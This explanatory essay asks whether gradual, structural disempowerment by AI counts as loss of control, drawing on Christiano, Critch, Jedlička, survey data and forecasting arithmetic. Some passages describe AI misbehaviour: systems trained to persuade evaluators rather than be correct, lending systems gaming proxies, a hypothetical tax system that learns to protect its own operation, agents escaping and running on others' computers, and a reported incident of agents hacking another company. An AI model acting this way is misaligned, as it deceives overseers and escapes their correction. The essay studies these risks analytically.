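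In Christiano's scenario, people would notice and repair the proxies for a while. Eventually the repairs would also become too complicated for human reasoning, and people would leave them to more trial and error, again with a measurable target. Christiano does not expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. The gains in wealth would be real for some time, and informed observers would disagree about whether the situation was good or bad. In the end, humanity would lose any real ability to influence the direction of society.

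That ending is almost the same as structural disempowerment, but Christiano presents it as a result of failing to solve intent alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. On his account, the police system that hides complaints is misaligned with a police chief who wants less crime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this goal misspecification. It cites an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

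This objection affects Kulveit and colleagues more than it might seem. They claim that society can drift while each system follows its local goals, but those goals may be badly chosen, so the claim does not establish that the systems are aligned with their owners.

Two versions of the lending system show what the objection covers. In the first, the bank scores the system on how many customers keep up their payments for a year. The system learns to offer loans with small early instalments and large later ones. Nearly everyone pays in the first year, many default in the third, and the bank loses money. The score was a poor proxy for what the bank wanted, so the system is misaligned with the bank.

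In the second version, the bank corrects the score to measure profit over the whole life of each loan. The system now lends mainly to large property companies, and small shops in the town close because they can't borrow. The bank is happy with the result and sees nothing wrong with the score, and improving the score further would not reopen the shops.

If every system understood perfectly what its owner wanted and tried to provide it, much of Christiano's scenario would disappear, including the deception of investors. The ten firms would still be stuck at −2, because the numbers already represent what the firms really want. A bad collective result therefore doesn't require poor proxies, although they may be the more common cause.

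In practice the two causes would be hard to separate. Shulman considered competitive pressure the main reason anyone would give inadequately aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. A bank might know its first-year score was crude and use it anyway because a rival was about to launch a similar product.

Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks, and preferred to speak of degrees. He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is very far from 1. If each handover preserved 99.99% of what people wanted, about 90% would remain after a thousand handovers, about 37% after ten thousand, and almost nothing after a million. This assumes that the losses multiply and that nobody corrects them, whereas Christiano would expect a reasonably aligned system to help correct them. Still, the arithmetic makes it doubtful that a real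 economy would ever contain only perfectly aligned systems. That case is an idealisation, useful mainly because it shows that perfect alignment with owners would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

### The firm, the market or the state as the misaligned party

Someone could accept that every AI system is loyal and still say that the bank, the market or the government in the story is a misaligned agent. Kulveit and colleagues come close to this view when they use the word "aligned" for economies and states as well as for AI systems.

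Critch was more cautious. He called processes like the group's walk to the restaurant "robust agent-agnostic processes". He treated competitive pressure as a control loop, much like a thermostat, that favours faster ways of producing things and eliminates slower ones, including people. He declined to call such processes agents because he thought it would cause more confusion than it was worth. For readers who wanted to do so anyway, he suggested an informal criterion, roughly that the process extends across several participants and tends to keep working when somebody interferes with one of them.

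Critch offered two explanations of the same catastrophe. One is that many agents together destroyed humanity, though none was mainly responsible. The other is that competitive pressure gradually excluded people from control and then from existence. He compared the two to chemical and biological descriptions of the human body. Using the first, one would try to give every agent a strong preference against marginalising people, and using the second, one would try to reduce the pressure. Critch thought both approaches were valuable and probably necessary.

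A firm is the easiest of these institutions to describe as an agent. It has a board that can receive a complaint and change a policy, and a court can hold it responsible. A market has nobody to complain to, so calling it misaligned doesn't identify anyone who could be corrected. It means that the market's results are not what people want, which is often true.

A misaligned bank is not a misaligned AI system. The objection shows that something in the story conflicts with human interests, but not that any AI system is misaligned. The exception is a company that AI runs entirely, with no person directing it. The company's goals are then the goals of its AI systems, so a misaligned company is a misaligned AI. Critch's automated companies are of this kind by the end of his story.

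Christiano asked Critch why a company would aim to maximise production if its systems were aligned with its shareholders. A loyal automated company would also trade quickly and produce efficiently, but it would eventually pay the proceeds to its owners, who could spend them on food and clean air. Critch replied that entities with no plan except to acquire more resources tend to defeat those that also care about things like people's relationships with their children.

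Christiano thought this advantage was far too small to matter. He roughly estimated that if everyone else saved 99% and one person saved only 95%, that person's share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold, but the person would still be about 5,000 times richer. He added that taxes typically move much more than this from heavy savers to light ones. Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could bring a substantial advantage early on, when companies and countries were racing to automate.

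They did not resolve this, but Critch was willing to call the automated companies in his story misaligned, though he preferred "imperfectly aligned". Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper on risk areas, wrote in a summary that the story depended on failures of both alignment and coordination, and that it would no longer seem very plausible if either were removed. Critch agreed. His story is therefore poor evidence that humanity could die out while every AI system served its owner.

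The concession matters less for structural disempowerment, which doesn't require extinction. Christiano's argument applies to people who own shares, or whose governments tax those who do. A company's loyalty to its shareholders doesn't protect someone who owns nothing and whose government no longer needs taxpayers or soldiers. In the discussion, Christiano treated the complaint that the economy serves some people better than others as important but separate from Critch's thesis about firms that fail their own shareholders. But that complaint is part of the question of whether most people could lose their influence.

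Another participant suggested a version of the story without disloyalty, in which leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that are mostly aligned but bad at bargaining. The systems make threats that they expect to work, and the resulting war moves too fast for the leaders to stop it. Shulman doubted that leaders would irrevocably trust systems so bad at forecasting. The participant answered that leaders might see the systems do well in other fields and wrongly assume they were competent in this one. In this version, the failure would come from incompetence, which Shah and colleagues would class as a mistake.

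The table shows how four readings of "misaligned" apply to this war and to four of the other cases. The second column shows whether an AI system defies its owner's instructions, and the third whether it fails to serve what the owner really wants.

| Case | Defies instructions | Fails the owner's real aims | Conflicts with society as a whole | An institution is the misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
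| Competing banks, each with a loyal lending system | No | No | Yes, if each system answers for the combined effect | Yes, if a market can be an agent |
| A lending system that its bank scores on first-year repayments | No | Yes | Probably, since borrowers default too | No, since the bank wants something else |
| An automated chief executive whose board has cancelled the check-ins | No | Yes for Christiano, partly for Critch | Yes, if the company harms the public | Yes, if the company no longer serves people |
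| Police systems that obey a government most citizens want to remove | No | No | Yes | Yes, the state |
| Military systems that misjudge each other and start a war no leader wanted | No | No, if the fault is incompetence | Unclear, since an error need not reflect a lasting tendency | Only if the rivalry between states counts as an agent |

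## Whether AI-driven disempowerment differs from ordinary institutional drift

Institutional drift is the slow movement of markets, bureaucracies or firms away from the interests of the people they serve. It can happen with or without AI, and markets and governments were failing people long before AI existed. Anyone who counts structural disempowerment as loss of control therefore has to explain why ordinary drift does not count too.

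A wheat farmer in 1900 sold at prices that depended on harvests and traders on other continents, borrowed at rates that moved with the supply of gold, and shipped grain on a railway owned by strangers. The traders, bankers and railway managers may all have done their jobs well, but none of them steered the whole system. If people lose control when they cannot steer what matters to them, the farmer had already lost it, and predicting that AI will cause loss of control would be little more than predicting that life will go on as before.

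The worry that nobody is in control is also old. Langdon Winner published *Autonomous Technology*, subtitled *Technics-out-of-Control as a Theme in Political Thought*, in 1977. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites the book for the idea that technology develops more or less by itself and overpowers society. People had this worry before most of them had used a computer, so it cannot be what sets AI apart.

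Some descriptions of AI risk fit older events almost as well. Chin classifies gradual disempowerment as a form of loss of control and describes it as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many agents instead of one. Apart from the AI, a bank run matches that description. Each depositor withdraws money for a sensible reason, and together they can ruin a sound bank.

Chin and colleagues, in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, accept that the potential for loss of control, as they define it, is not new. Critics would call this a fault in the definition. If every society has lost control to some extent, the probability of loss of control is 100%, which is uninformative, and regulators cannot prevent something that has already happened.

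Chin and colleagues regard the overlap with ordinary institutional drift as a finding, since for them control comes in degrees. They want to strengthen the human systems that people need to survive and flourish, and if control can fail in familiar ways, familiar remedies may work. Their approach provides a way to measure control, but forecasters also need a threshold for saying it has been lost, just as doctors need a blood pressure reading above which to diagnose hypertension.

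People who think AI-driven disempowerment differs from ordinary institutional drift might argue that institutions would stop needing people, that people could no longer reverse the change, that all of humanity would lose influence instead of some people losing it to others, or that AI itself would be the cause.

### Institutions that do not need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people largely because they need them. Slavery is a hard case for this argument because it shows that an institution can depend heavily on people and still ignore what they want. In the late eighteenth century, enslaved people made up about nine-tenths of the population of Saint-Domingue, the French colony that is now Haiti, and its plantations could not run without them. Their owners still gave them almost no say in anything and worked many of them to death.

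But the enslaved people rebelled in 1791 and won independence by 1804. Their owners' dependence on their labor had not protected them, but it meant they could stop work, and they vastly outnumbered their owners. If machines had done the work, they would have had much less power to resist. Kulveit and colleagues see the same dependence behind gentler changes. They argue that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies after two generations partly because their autocratic governments had to invest in education.

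Oil states complicate the argument because they already need little from most of their citizens. But they still need elites and the army, and use their wealth to keep them loyal. AI would make a difference in kind only if a state could also do without human soldiers and officials. Until then, a state that relied on AI would look much like an oil state, so a real difference could go unnoticed for decades.

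### Changes that people cannot reverse

Fossil fuels show that a change can be extremely hard to reverse even when AI played no part in it. Societies built their towns, factories and power stations around coal and oil before they understood the fuels' effect on the climate. Nobody chose that effect, and no single driver or power company can undo it.

Some entrenched systems change when one body has authority over everyone. Jedlička gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. Parliament settled a conflict between rival British gauges in 1846, and in the United States one gauge replaced more than twenty others after the Union won the Civil War. These changes were costly, but railway gauges did not weaken Parliament, whereas AI might weaken the institutions and movements that could reverse its effects.

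*Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theory of why capitalism survives its crises, includes a model in which an elite shares just enough with everyone else to make revolt not worthwhile. Suppose the economy produces 100 a year, a successful revolt would give ordinary people 60, and a failed one would leave them with nothing. If a revolt has an even chance of success, it is worth 30 to them on average, so the elite shares 30 and keeps 70. If AI surveillance cuts the chance of success to one in ten, a revolt is worth only 6, and the elite can keep 94 without any change in its attitude to the public.

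People can protect themselves by turning temporary power into lasting rights. In the model, promises made under threat of revolt are not credible once the threat has passed, which is why people demand the vote, constitutional rights and automatic welfare payments. Such rights might survive for a while after revolt had become hopeless, but the model assumes that keeping them in force takes continuing political work.

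Elites do not always make the concessions that would save them. Russia's autocracy refused to make them until 1917, and the model does not predict stability in such a case. In the past, refusal could end in revolution. If AI made refusal safe for elites, that would be a more important change than the difficulty of reversal, which is already common.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper about the middle of the century, gives a more ordinary cause for irreversibility. In its scenario, AI-mediated information keeps governments reacting to whatever is causing outrage. Economists who could forecast distant dangers leave because emergencies keep interrupting their work, and the institutions eventually lose the ability to plan ahead. The paper concludes that disempowerment "locks in through normal institutional incentives". Newspapers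 and television could drive forecasters out of a finance ministry in the same way, so in this scenario AI looks like an accelerator of institutional drift.

### Losses that fall on everyone

When people lost influence in the past, other people usually gained it. For example, landlords who enclosed common land gained control of it at the villagers' expense. Structural disempowerment might be different if everyone lost influence to systems that no one directed.

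But groups have drifted away from a shared goal before without anyone else taking over. Chin and colleagues give the example of a research community that gradually moves from trying to publish good research to trying to publish as much as possible. This reportedly happened in psychology, where it led to a crisis over results that other researchers could not reproduce. Each researcher needed publications to get a job, and the field as a whole became worse at finding things out.

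This case is small, and outsiders such as funding bodies could help to correct it, whereas humanity as a whole has no outsiders to help. The difference therefore matters in principle, but it would be a poor test of whether the process had started, because many people would probably benefit in the early stages, including the owners and employees of AI companies. A definition that required everyone to lose would also exclude rule by the hundred owners.

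### AI as the cause

Jedlička argues that inventions usually act as catalysts and do not move history by themselves. The printing press allowed Reformation ideas to reach a mass public, and he thinks it plausibly played a part in the conflicts that followed, including the Thirty Years' War. It would still be odd to describe those wars as a loss of control over printing presses.

Unlike a printing press, an AI system can make decisions as well as carry them out. It can write a pamphlet, decide who should see it and answer the readers' letters. This gives some reason to say that AI would be responsible for a change in a way that the press was not.

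It is harder to say how much of a particular change AI has caused. Suppose a bank has wanted to close its branch in a small town for years, and now closes it and sends all loan applications to an AI system. AI made the closure easier, but the bank might have closed the branch anyway after merging with a rival. The residents have lost the same influence in either case. Jedlička makes the related point that the political effect of redundancies may depend less on whether AI caused them than on what the public blames.

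AI's causal role therefore helps decide whether "loss of control over AI" is an accurate name, but it does not show that people's position is worse than it was under older kinds of drift. Losing the means to correct the drift would show that, and it is the best of the four candidates for a cut-off. No society has yet lost those means, so this is still a prediction.

### The flash crash of 2010

The fall in share prices over a few minutes on 6 May 2010 is a small example of automated systems producing an outcome that nobody chose. American regulators later traced much of the fall to an investment fund that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

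High-speed trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. To use invented numbers, if 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If the extra trading doubled the volume, it would try to sell 9,000. The fund's program was following its instructions, and as far as anyone knows, most of the others were too.

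The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and most prices soon recovered. Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. The regulators' explanation is incomplete. Some researchers doubt that the fund's sale was the main cause, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with placing large orders that he meant to cancel. Although he may have wanted prices to fall, hardly anyone wanted the crash.

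The programs were simple by today's standards, but they caused the outcome or at least made it much worse. The market still needed human investors, though, and people recovered control within minutes. An event is therefore not a lasting loss of control just because machines caused an unwanted result.

The recovery depended on conditions that competing banks might not provide. One exchange could stop everybody trading the contract at once, and traders could see the fall on their screens and knew roughly what the shares had been worth that morning. If citizens gradually lost their influence over credit, they would have no agreed level to return to, because people would argue about how much influence they used to have and whether they had lost any.

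### Jedlička's critique

All this assumes that people would not stop the process in time. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this assumption makes gradual scenarios much less plausible. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues' account and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms both include only feedback that reinforces the danger, and none that makes people more likely to fight back. For example, job losses weaken workers politically, and weaker workers cannot prevent further job losses.

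Jedlička traces this to technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and dictates how society changes. He thinks a realistic account would have to include resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He also points to the American screenwriters' strike of 2023 and to hunger strikes against AI development. Many of the workers whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be able to organise more easily than earlier workers did.

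Jedlička also thinks predictions can change politics. Marx's theory of class conflict, for example, gave political movements ideas that they used to change the society he had described. Jedlička expects that AI could divide people into "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on it, and radicals who oppose it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. Warnings about disempowerment might then help prevent it.

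Adoption would also be uneven. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States and a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese government tightly controls its economy. Jedlička therefore doubts that all three would reach the "global and permanent" disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

*The Dispossessed* (2026), a study of large land acquisitions in Africa, offers some evidence that people who lose influence can push back. Near these acquisitions, traditional authorities lost standing and the media carried more stories about land rights and corruption. Over the next electoral cycle, four or five years, turnout rose and opposition parties gained support, although the effect on support for ruling parties was less clear. Protest was strongest where domestic investors had acquired community or state land.

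Part of the critique, that Kulveit and colleagues leave out corrective feedback, is exaggerated. They discuss strikes, elections and revolt, and their central claim is that these would lose their force. However, they say little about how a real conflict would unfold.

Jedlička's own examples also show how much resistance depends on leverage. The Luddites lost when the government sent troops against them and made machine-breaking a capital crime. The screenwriters could strike effectively because studios still needed their scripts. The African communities had votes that opposition parties wanted. These cases don't show what would happen if employers could replace strikers overnight or a government no longer needed to win elections.

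Resistance would therefore have to succeed before people lost their leverage. Elections every four or five years might be frequent enough if firms and ministries took decades to delegate their decisions, but not if they took only a few years. Jedlička does not settle whether resistance would succeed in time, and he accepts that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. He also concedes that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that societies' past success in correcting themselves does not guarantee that they would do so with AI.

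His point about uneven adoption is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that countries that delegated less to AI would fall behind, but countries that fall behind often survive. One where people kept their influence could serve as an example or a refuge. Disempowerment would become global only if rivals forced that country to change or made it too poor to continue.

Even if Jedlička is right, his critique mainly affects how likely structural disempowerment is. If resistance failed, the outcome could still be loss of control. His critique also suggests that the path there would look more like the history of industrialisation, with strikes, compromises and reversals, than like a steady decline.

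### What studies of AI users have found

Researchers can already study whether relying on AI weakens people's judgement. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe several such studies in the *International AI Safety Report*, including the tumour-detection and annotation studies mentioned earlier. *Who's in Charge?* provides evidence from real conversations with a chatbot.

| Subject | Design | Main result |
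|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | Clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI, three months after AI support arrived | About 6% lower |
| Critical thinking | Comparison of AI use and self-assessed critical thinking among 666 people | Heavier users had lower scores |
| Automation bias | Randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions on an annotation task | People corrected fewer errors when this took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI |
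| Disempowerment in chatbot use | Automated classification of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 | Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality in 0.076% of conversations |

The fall in tumour detection is worrying because the skill matters, but other things may have changed in those three months. The study of critical thinking cannot establish the direction of causation, since people who dislike demanding mental work may be more likely to use AI. The experiment gives better evidence that inconvenience makes people accept errors, but it could not randomly assign people's attitudes to AI, and an annotation task is very different from running a ministry.

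Bengio and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a chatbot writing assistant shifted both what people wrote and their opinions towards its suggestions. This is closer to a loss of influence than a decline in skill, because it affects what people want.

*Who's in Charge?* distinguishes potential from actual disempowerment. A conversation has severe potential if, for example, the AI confirms someone's delusion that the government is persecuting them. It counts as actual disempowerment if the person then shows signs of having acted on a false belief, or regrets having sent a message the AI wrote. The researchers found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%, which would be about 720 and 270 of the 1.5 million. They regard these figures as lower bounds because people may never return to the chatbot to say what happened.

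About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software. Severe potential to distort beliefs was rare, but at an assumed 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 such conversations daily.

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, classified the conversations. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale a one-level difference can be quite a large disagreement. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot, and the other two helped to write Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment. The findings may still be right, but independent researchers would need access to similar data to check them.

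Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more positively than average. The researchers suggest that people's short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term interests, or that people may strongly want to defer to others. Either explanation would weaken Jedlička's expectation of resistance, at least among people who like the advice they are getting.

These studies do not show that AI is unlike earlier technology. Researchers found automation bias in aviation systems that did not use AI. People missed problems the systems failed to flag and followed their bad advice. Losing a skill also does not always mean losing influence. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still go where they want with GPS. The clinicians' case would be more serious if the AI failed, or if they could no longer tell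 when it was wrong.

### From individuals to societies

A translator who never uses a chatbot can lose most of their bargaining power when their clients start using AI, even if their judgement is as good as ever. Studying the translator's mind would not detect this loss. Conversely, a country's citizens might all become worse at mental arithmetic and still be able to vote out their government.

*Who's in Charge?* similarly distinguishes situational disempowerment from living in a world that does not match one's values. People may see their circumstances clearly and act on their values, yet still be unable to change those circumstances. The low rates of severe disempowerment in chatbot conversations are therefore poor evidence that society is safe from structural disempowerment.

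The total effect of many individual changes depends on whether they point in the same direction. Suppose chatbots changed the votes of 1% of an electorate. If half switched from one party to its rival and half switched the other way, the result would stay the same. If all switched in the same direction, the gap between the parties would change by two percentage points, enough to decide a close election. Studies that measure only how often people defer to AI cannot distinguish these cases.

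*Who's in Charge?* suggests one way individual effects could become structural. Before AI replaces people entirely, people without AI may have to compete with teams of people and AI. If these teams win while producing work that expresses their members' values less faithfully, more and more of the economy and culture could move away from what people want. Testing this would require comparing the teams' work with what their members say they value, then checking whether the teams whose work matched those values least were gaining customers.

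## How counting it changes the estimated likelihood

Nobody has tested structural disempowerment on a whole economy, so any probability for it has to come from judgement. A forecaster's estimate depends on both their beliefs and which outcomes the question covers.

Suppose a forecaster considers 100 equally likely futures. Five contain an active loss of control, for example because an agent escapes its engineers and nobody can shut it down. Ten contain structural disempowerment, and two of those ten also contain an active loss of control. If "loss of control" means only the active kind, its probability is 5%. If it means either kind, its probability is 13% rather than 15%, because adding 5 and 10 counts the two shared futures twice.

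Counting structural disempowerment as loss of control cannot lower the estimated likelihood, because every future that counted under the narrower definition still counts. A forecaster who thinks structural disempowerment is impossible would give the same estimate, such as 5%, under either definition. If a forecaster instead expects a misaligned AI to cause loss of control in 5 of 100 possible futures and structural disempowerment to occur in 10, the wider estimate must lie between 10%, if all 5 are among the 10, and 15%, if none are.

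This holds only if the wider definition adds cases and removes none. The broad definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* removes some, because it would hardly cover the escaped agent that sits harmlessly on idle computers. If that is all that happens in two of the three futures with only an active loss of control, the forecaster's total is 11%. Someone who thought most escapes would be harmless and structural disempowerment very unlikely could even end up below 5%.

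Suppose two experts agree about all 100 futures, but one reports 5% and the other 13% because only the second counts structural disempowerment as loss of control. A journalist would probably write that they disagree about how dangerous AI is. A third expert might also report 13% because she expects many systems to escape, even though she thinks gradual disempowerment is unrealistic. An expert who switched from the narrower definition to the broader one would seem to have become much more worried, even if her beliefs had not changed.

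### When one kind leads to the other

Structural disempowerment and loss of control to a misaligned AI are separate events, so both can happen in the same future. Structural disempowerment gives a misaligned system more access and leaves fewer people able to stop it. For example, a tax office might replace most of its staff with a system that works as intended for fifteen years, then install a successor that has learned to protect its own operation. By then, nobody in the office would know the accounts well enough to notice or be able to collect taxes without the system.

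The forecaster in the example already assumes a connection like this. An active loss of control happens in two of the ten futures with structural disempowerment, or 20%, but in three of the other 90, or about 3%. If she decided that the connection was stronger, and that it happened in six of the ten, her narrow estimate would rise from 5% to 9%. Her wide estimate would stay at 13%, because it already included those futures. Widening the definition would then add four percentage points instead of eight.

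Counting structural disempowerment as loss of control raises the estimate by its probability multiplied by the share of those futures that contain no active loss of control. In the original example, that is 10% times 80%, or eight percentage points. The choice of definition therefore hardly affects the estimate for someone who thinks obedient systems are almost always followed by disobedient ones.

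One outcome could also prevent the other. If a system seized power in 2035, it would cut short a slow process that might otherwise have taken until 2060. A forecaster who expects this will assign little probability to both happening, so widening the definition will add nearly the full ten points.

### Probability and harm

In the example, counting structural disempowerment makes loss of control 2.6 times as likely. Expected harm, which is each outcome's probability multiplied by how bad it would be, rises by the same factor only if the added futures are as bad as those already counted. The table gives every future with an active loss of control a harm of 100 and varies the harm of the eight futures with only structural disempowerment.

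| Harm in a future with only structural disempowerment | Expected harm, active kind only | Expected harm, either kind | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 13 | 2.6 times |
| 40 | 5 | 8.2 | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 5 | 5.8 | 1.2 times |

Someone who cares mainly about health and income might choose 10 for a society in which people live comfortably but no longer decide anything important. Kulveit and colleagues, who call even that outcome a disaster, would choose a much higher number. Someone could also go above 100, because a population that nobody needs might never regain its influence, whereas a country might eventually recapture an escaped system.

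The definition changes only how much of the expected harm the forecaster counts as loss of control, and the 100 futures stay the same whichever number she chooses.

### Capabilities, dates and duration

A wider definition of loss of control also includes outcomes that require less capable AI. To escape from its owner, a system needs skills such as hiding its intentions and continuing to run on other people's computers, whereas a lending system can displace loan officers just by being cheaper or faster. Kulveit and colleagues think that incremental improvements in AI could be enough to cause structural disempowerment.

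The difference is smaller than it looks, because the full version of the structural disempowerment argument requires AI that can do almost every task, including hacking and persuasion. The early stages, when people still hold many jobs and some influence, require less. Some of the skills AI would need to escape human control have also arrived early. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 while trying to solve a problem. Competing banks had not taken over any country's credit by then.

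Counting structural disempowerment can also make the estimated date of loss of control earlier, but never later. If structural disempowerment becomes hard to reverse in 2040 and a system escapes in 2050, a forecaster using the narrow definition dates the loss of control to 2050, and one using the wide definition dates it to 2040. The wide date is much harder to determine, because an escape happens on a particular day, while nobody could name the day on which voters lost their influence. Two people betting on the outcome would have to agree in advance on a measurable sign, such as the share of laws that AI systems draft without substantial human changes.

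The deadline matters for the same reason. A process that takes thirty years adds little to a forecast for 2030 but possibly a great deal to one for 2100. Researchers also disagree about when the necessary capabilities will arrive. AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers since 2016, asked in its latest survey when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they put the 50% date at 2098. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian financial press report, the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Since structural disempowerment depends on AI replacing people at work, a forecaster could take either date as a starting point.

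The estimate also depends on how long people must be without influence. Suppose they recover it within fifty years in five of the eight futures that contain only structural disempowerment. If the definition requires a permanent loss, the wide estimate falls from 13% to 8%. If a loss of ten years is enough, the forecaster might have to add seven futures in which people regain their influence after a decade or two, which would raise the estimate to 20%. The estimate for active loss of control depends less on this choice, but it could still change, since engineers might recapture a system after several years.

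### How wording changes researchers' answers

All of this assumes that forecasters reason consistently, and survey respondents do not always do so. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects as a known weakness of expert surveys, because differently worded questions have produced substantially different results.

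*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which asked 2,778 researchers about the worst outcomes of AI but gave different respondents different versions of the question.

| What the respondents put a probability on | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
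| Human inability to control advanced AI systems causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The other two versions each describe only part of what the general one covers, so their answers should be no higher. Adding the deadline lowered the mean slightly. But specifying a cause doubled the median, even though any future in which uncontrollable AI disempowers humanity is also one in which AI advances do so. Some of the difference may be chance, since different people answered each version. Naming a cause may also make the outcome easier to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a similar result in 1983, when people judged a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

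Survey respondents could rate the narrow kind of loss of control as more probable than the wide kind, which can't be right because the wide kind includes the narrow one. They might also give a higher probability when asked about a scenario with competing banks and redundant workers than when asked about disempowerment in general, because the scenario tells a story.

AI Impacts collected answers for its next survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median answer to the general question was 10%, double the previous figure, but the mean had risen only to 18.3%. People tend to give round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that figure. The combined mean was 18.2%, almost the same as for the general version alone.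 Wording may have mattered less this time, or one of the other two versions may have had a higher mean and the other a lower one.

About 10% of the invited researchers replied. People at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because they now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers also predate developments in 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think today.

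Portfolio rightly warns readers not to treat these figures as the probability of extinction, because the question also covers disempowerment on a similar scale. The question doesn't specify how the disempowerment comes about, so a respondent could include cases caused by obedient systems run by competing firms. The survey's count is therefore already wide in that respect, though it covers only losses as permanent and severe as extinction. A society whose people live comfortably but have no influence might or might not qualify, and we can't tell how many respondents had one in mind.

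Other answers suggest that some respondents may have had structural disempowerment in mind. Between 69% and 72% thought that authoritarian control of populations and growing inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. But people can worry more about a likely harm than about a worse and less likely one, so these percentages do not show how respondents would divide the 10%.

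*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows a much larger gap. An audience at Harvard answered a reworded version of the general question, and their median answer fell in the 40–60% range. The new version specified that AI development would be "unimpeded", which would tend to raise the answer. But the audience had also chosen to attend an event on the subject and answered more than two years after the original respondents, so the gap can't be attributed to the wording.

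### Published estimates

No estimate published in 2025 or 2026 seems to give a separate probability for gradual or structural disempowerment. Most forecasts combine it with other outcomes, leave it out, or don't make clear which they do. The popular term "doom" adds to the ambiguity because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes, people use it to mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe.

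David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, may be the person best placed to provide the missing number. In August 2025 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he put the probability of doom by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. But that figure covers every route to doom, including a takeover by misaligned systems. His estimate for structural disempowerment could even be higher, because a future in which people were powerless but lived well might not destroy most of what they value, and so might not count as doom.

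Paul Christiano gave more useful figures in a 2023 post about his views on doom. The online reference Longterm Wiki notes that he distinguished extinction from loss of control over civilisation's future. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, and the probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete at 46%. The 46% is the sum of the 22%, 9% for most people dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other irreversible mistakes, such as creating a permanent dystopia. He warned that the numbers were not precise or stable.

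Christiano's two figures differ widely, though he did not change his mind between them. The 15% is the closest there is to a published estimate of structural disempowerment by someone who had described the process in detail. It is only a rough match, because it includes dictatorships and unwise commitments that leaders might make on purpose, and because his takeover figure might include some of the slow failures he described in 2019.

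Christiano's more recent warning does not include a number. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". That timing fits an escaping AI system better than a slow decline in voters' influence, though the wording could cover both.

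In the same week, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times article that reported this included a summary that said "this decade" instead, which would leave about four years rather than ten. Extinction is a far narrower outcome than disempowerment, so neither version gives an estimate for the bank scenario. The newspaper also quoted David Krueger, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, who said that people were handing over more and more power to AI as it automated the economy, but he did not give a probability.

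The closest survey evidence comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026). They asked 272 experts about 24 risks in three rounds, showing them each other's answers between rounds. The risks included misalignment and the loss of human agency, which includes people delegating key decisions to AI systems. The experts put the chance that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at about 17% without pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, and 9% with them. They put all 24 risks, including loss of agency, above 5%.

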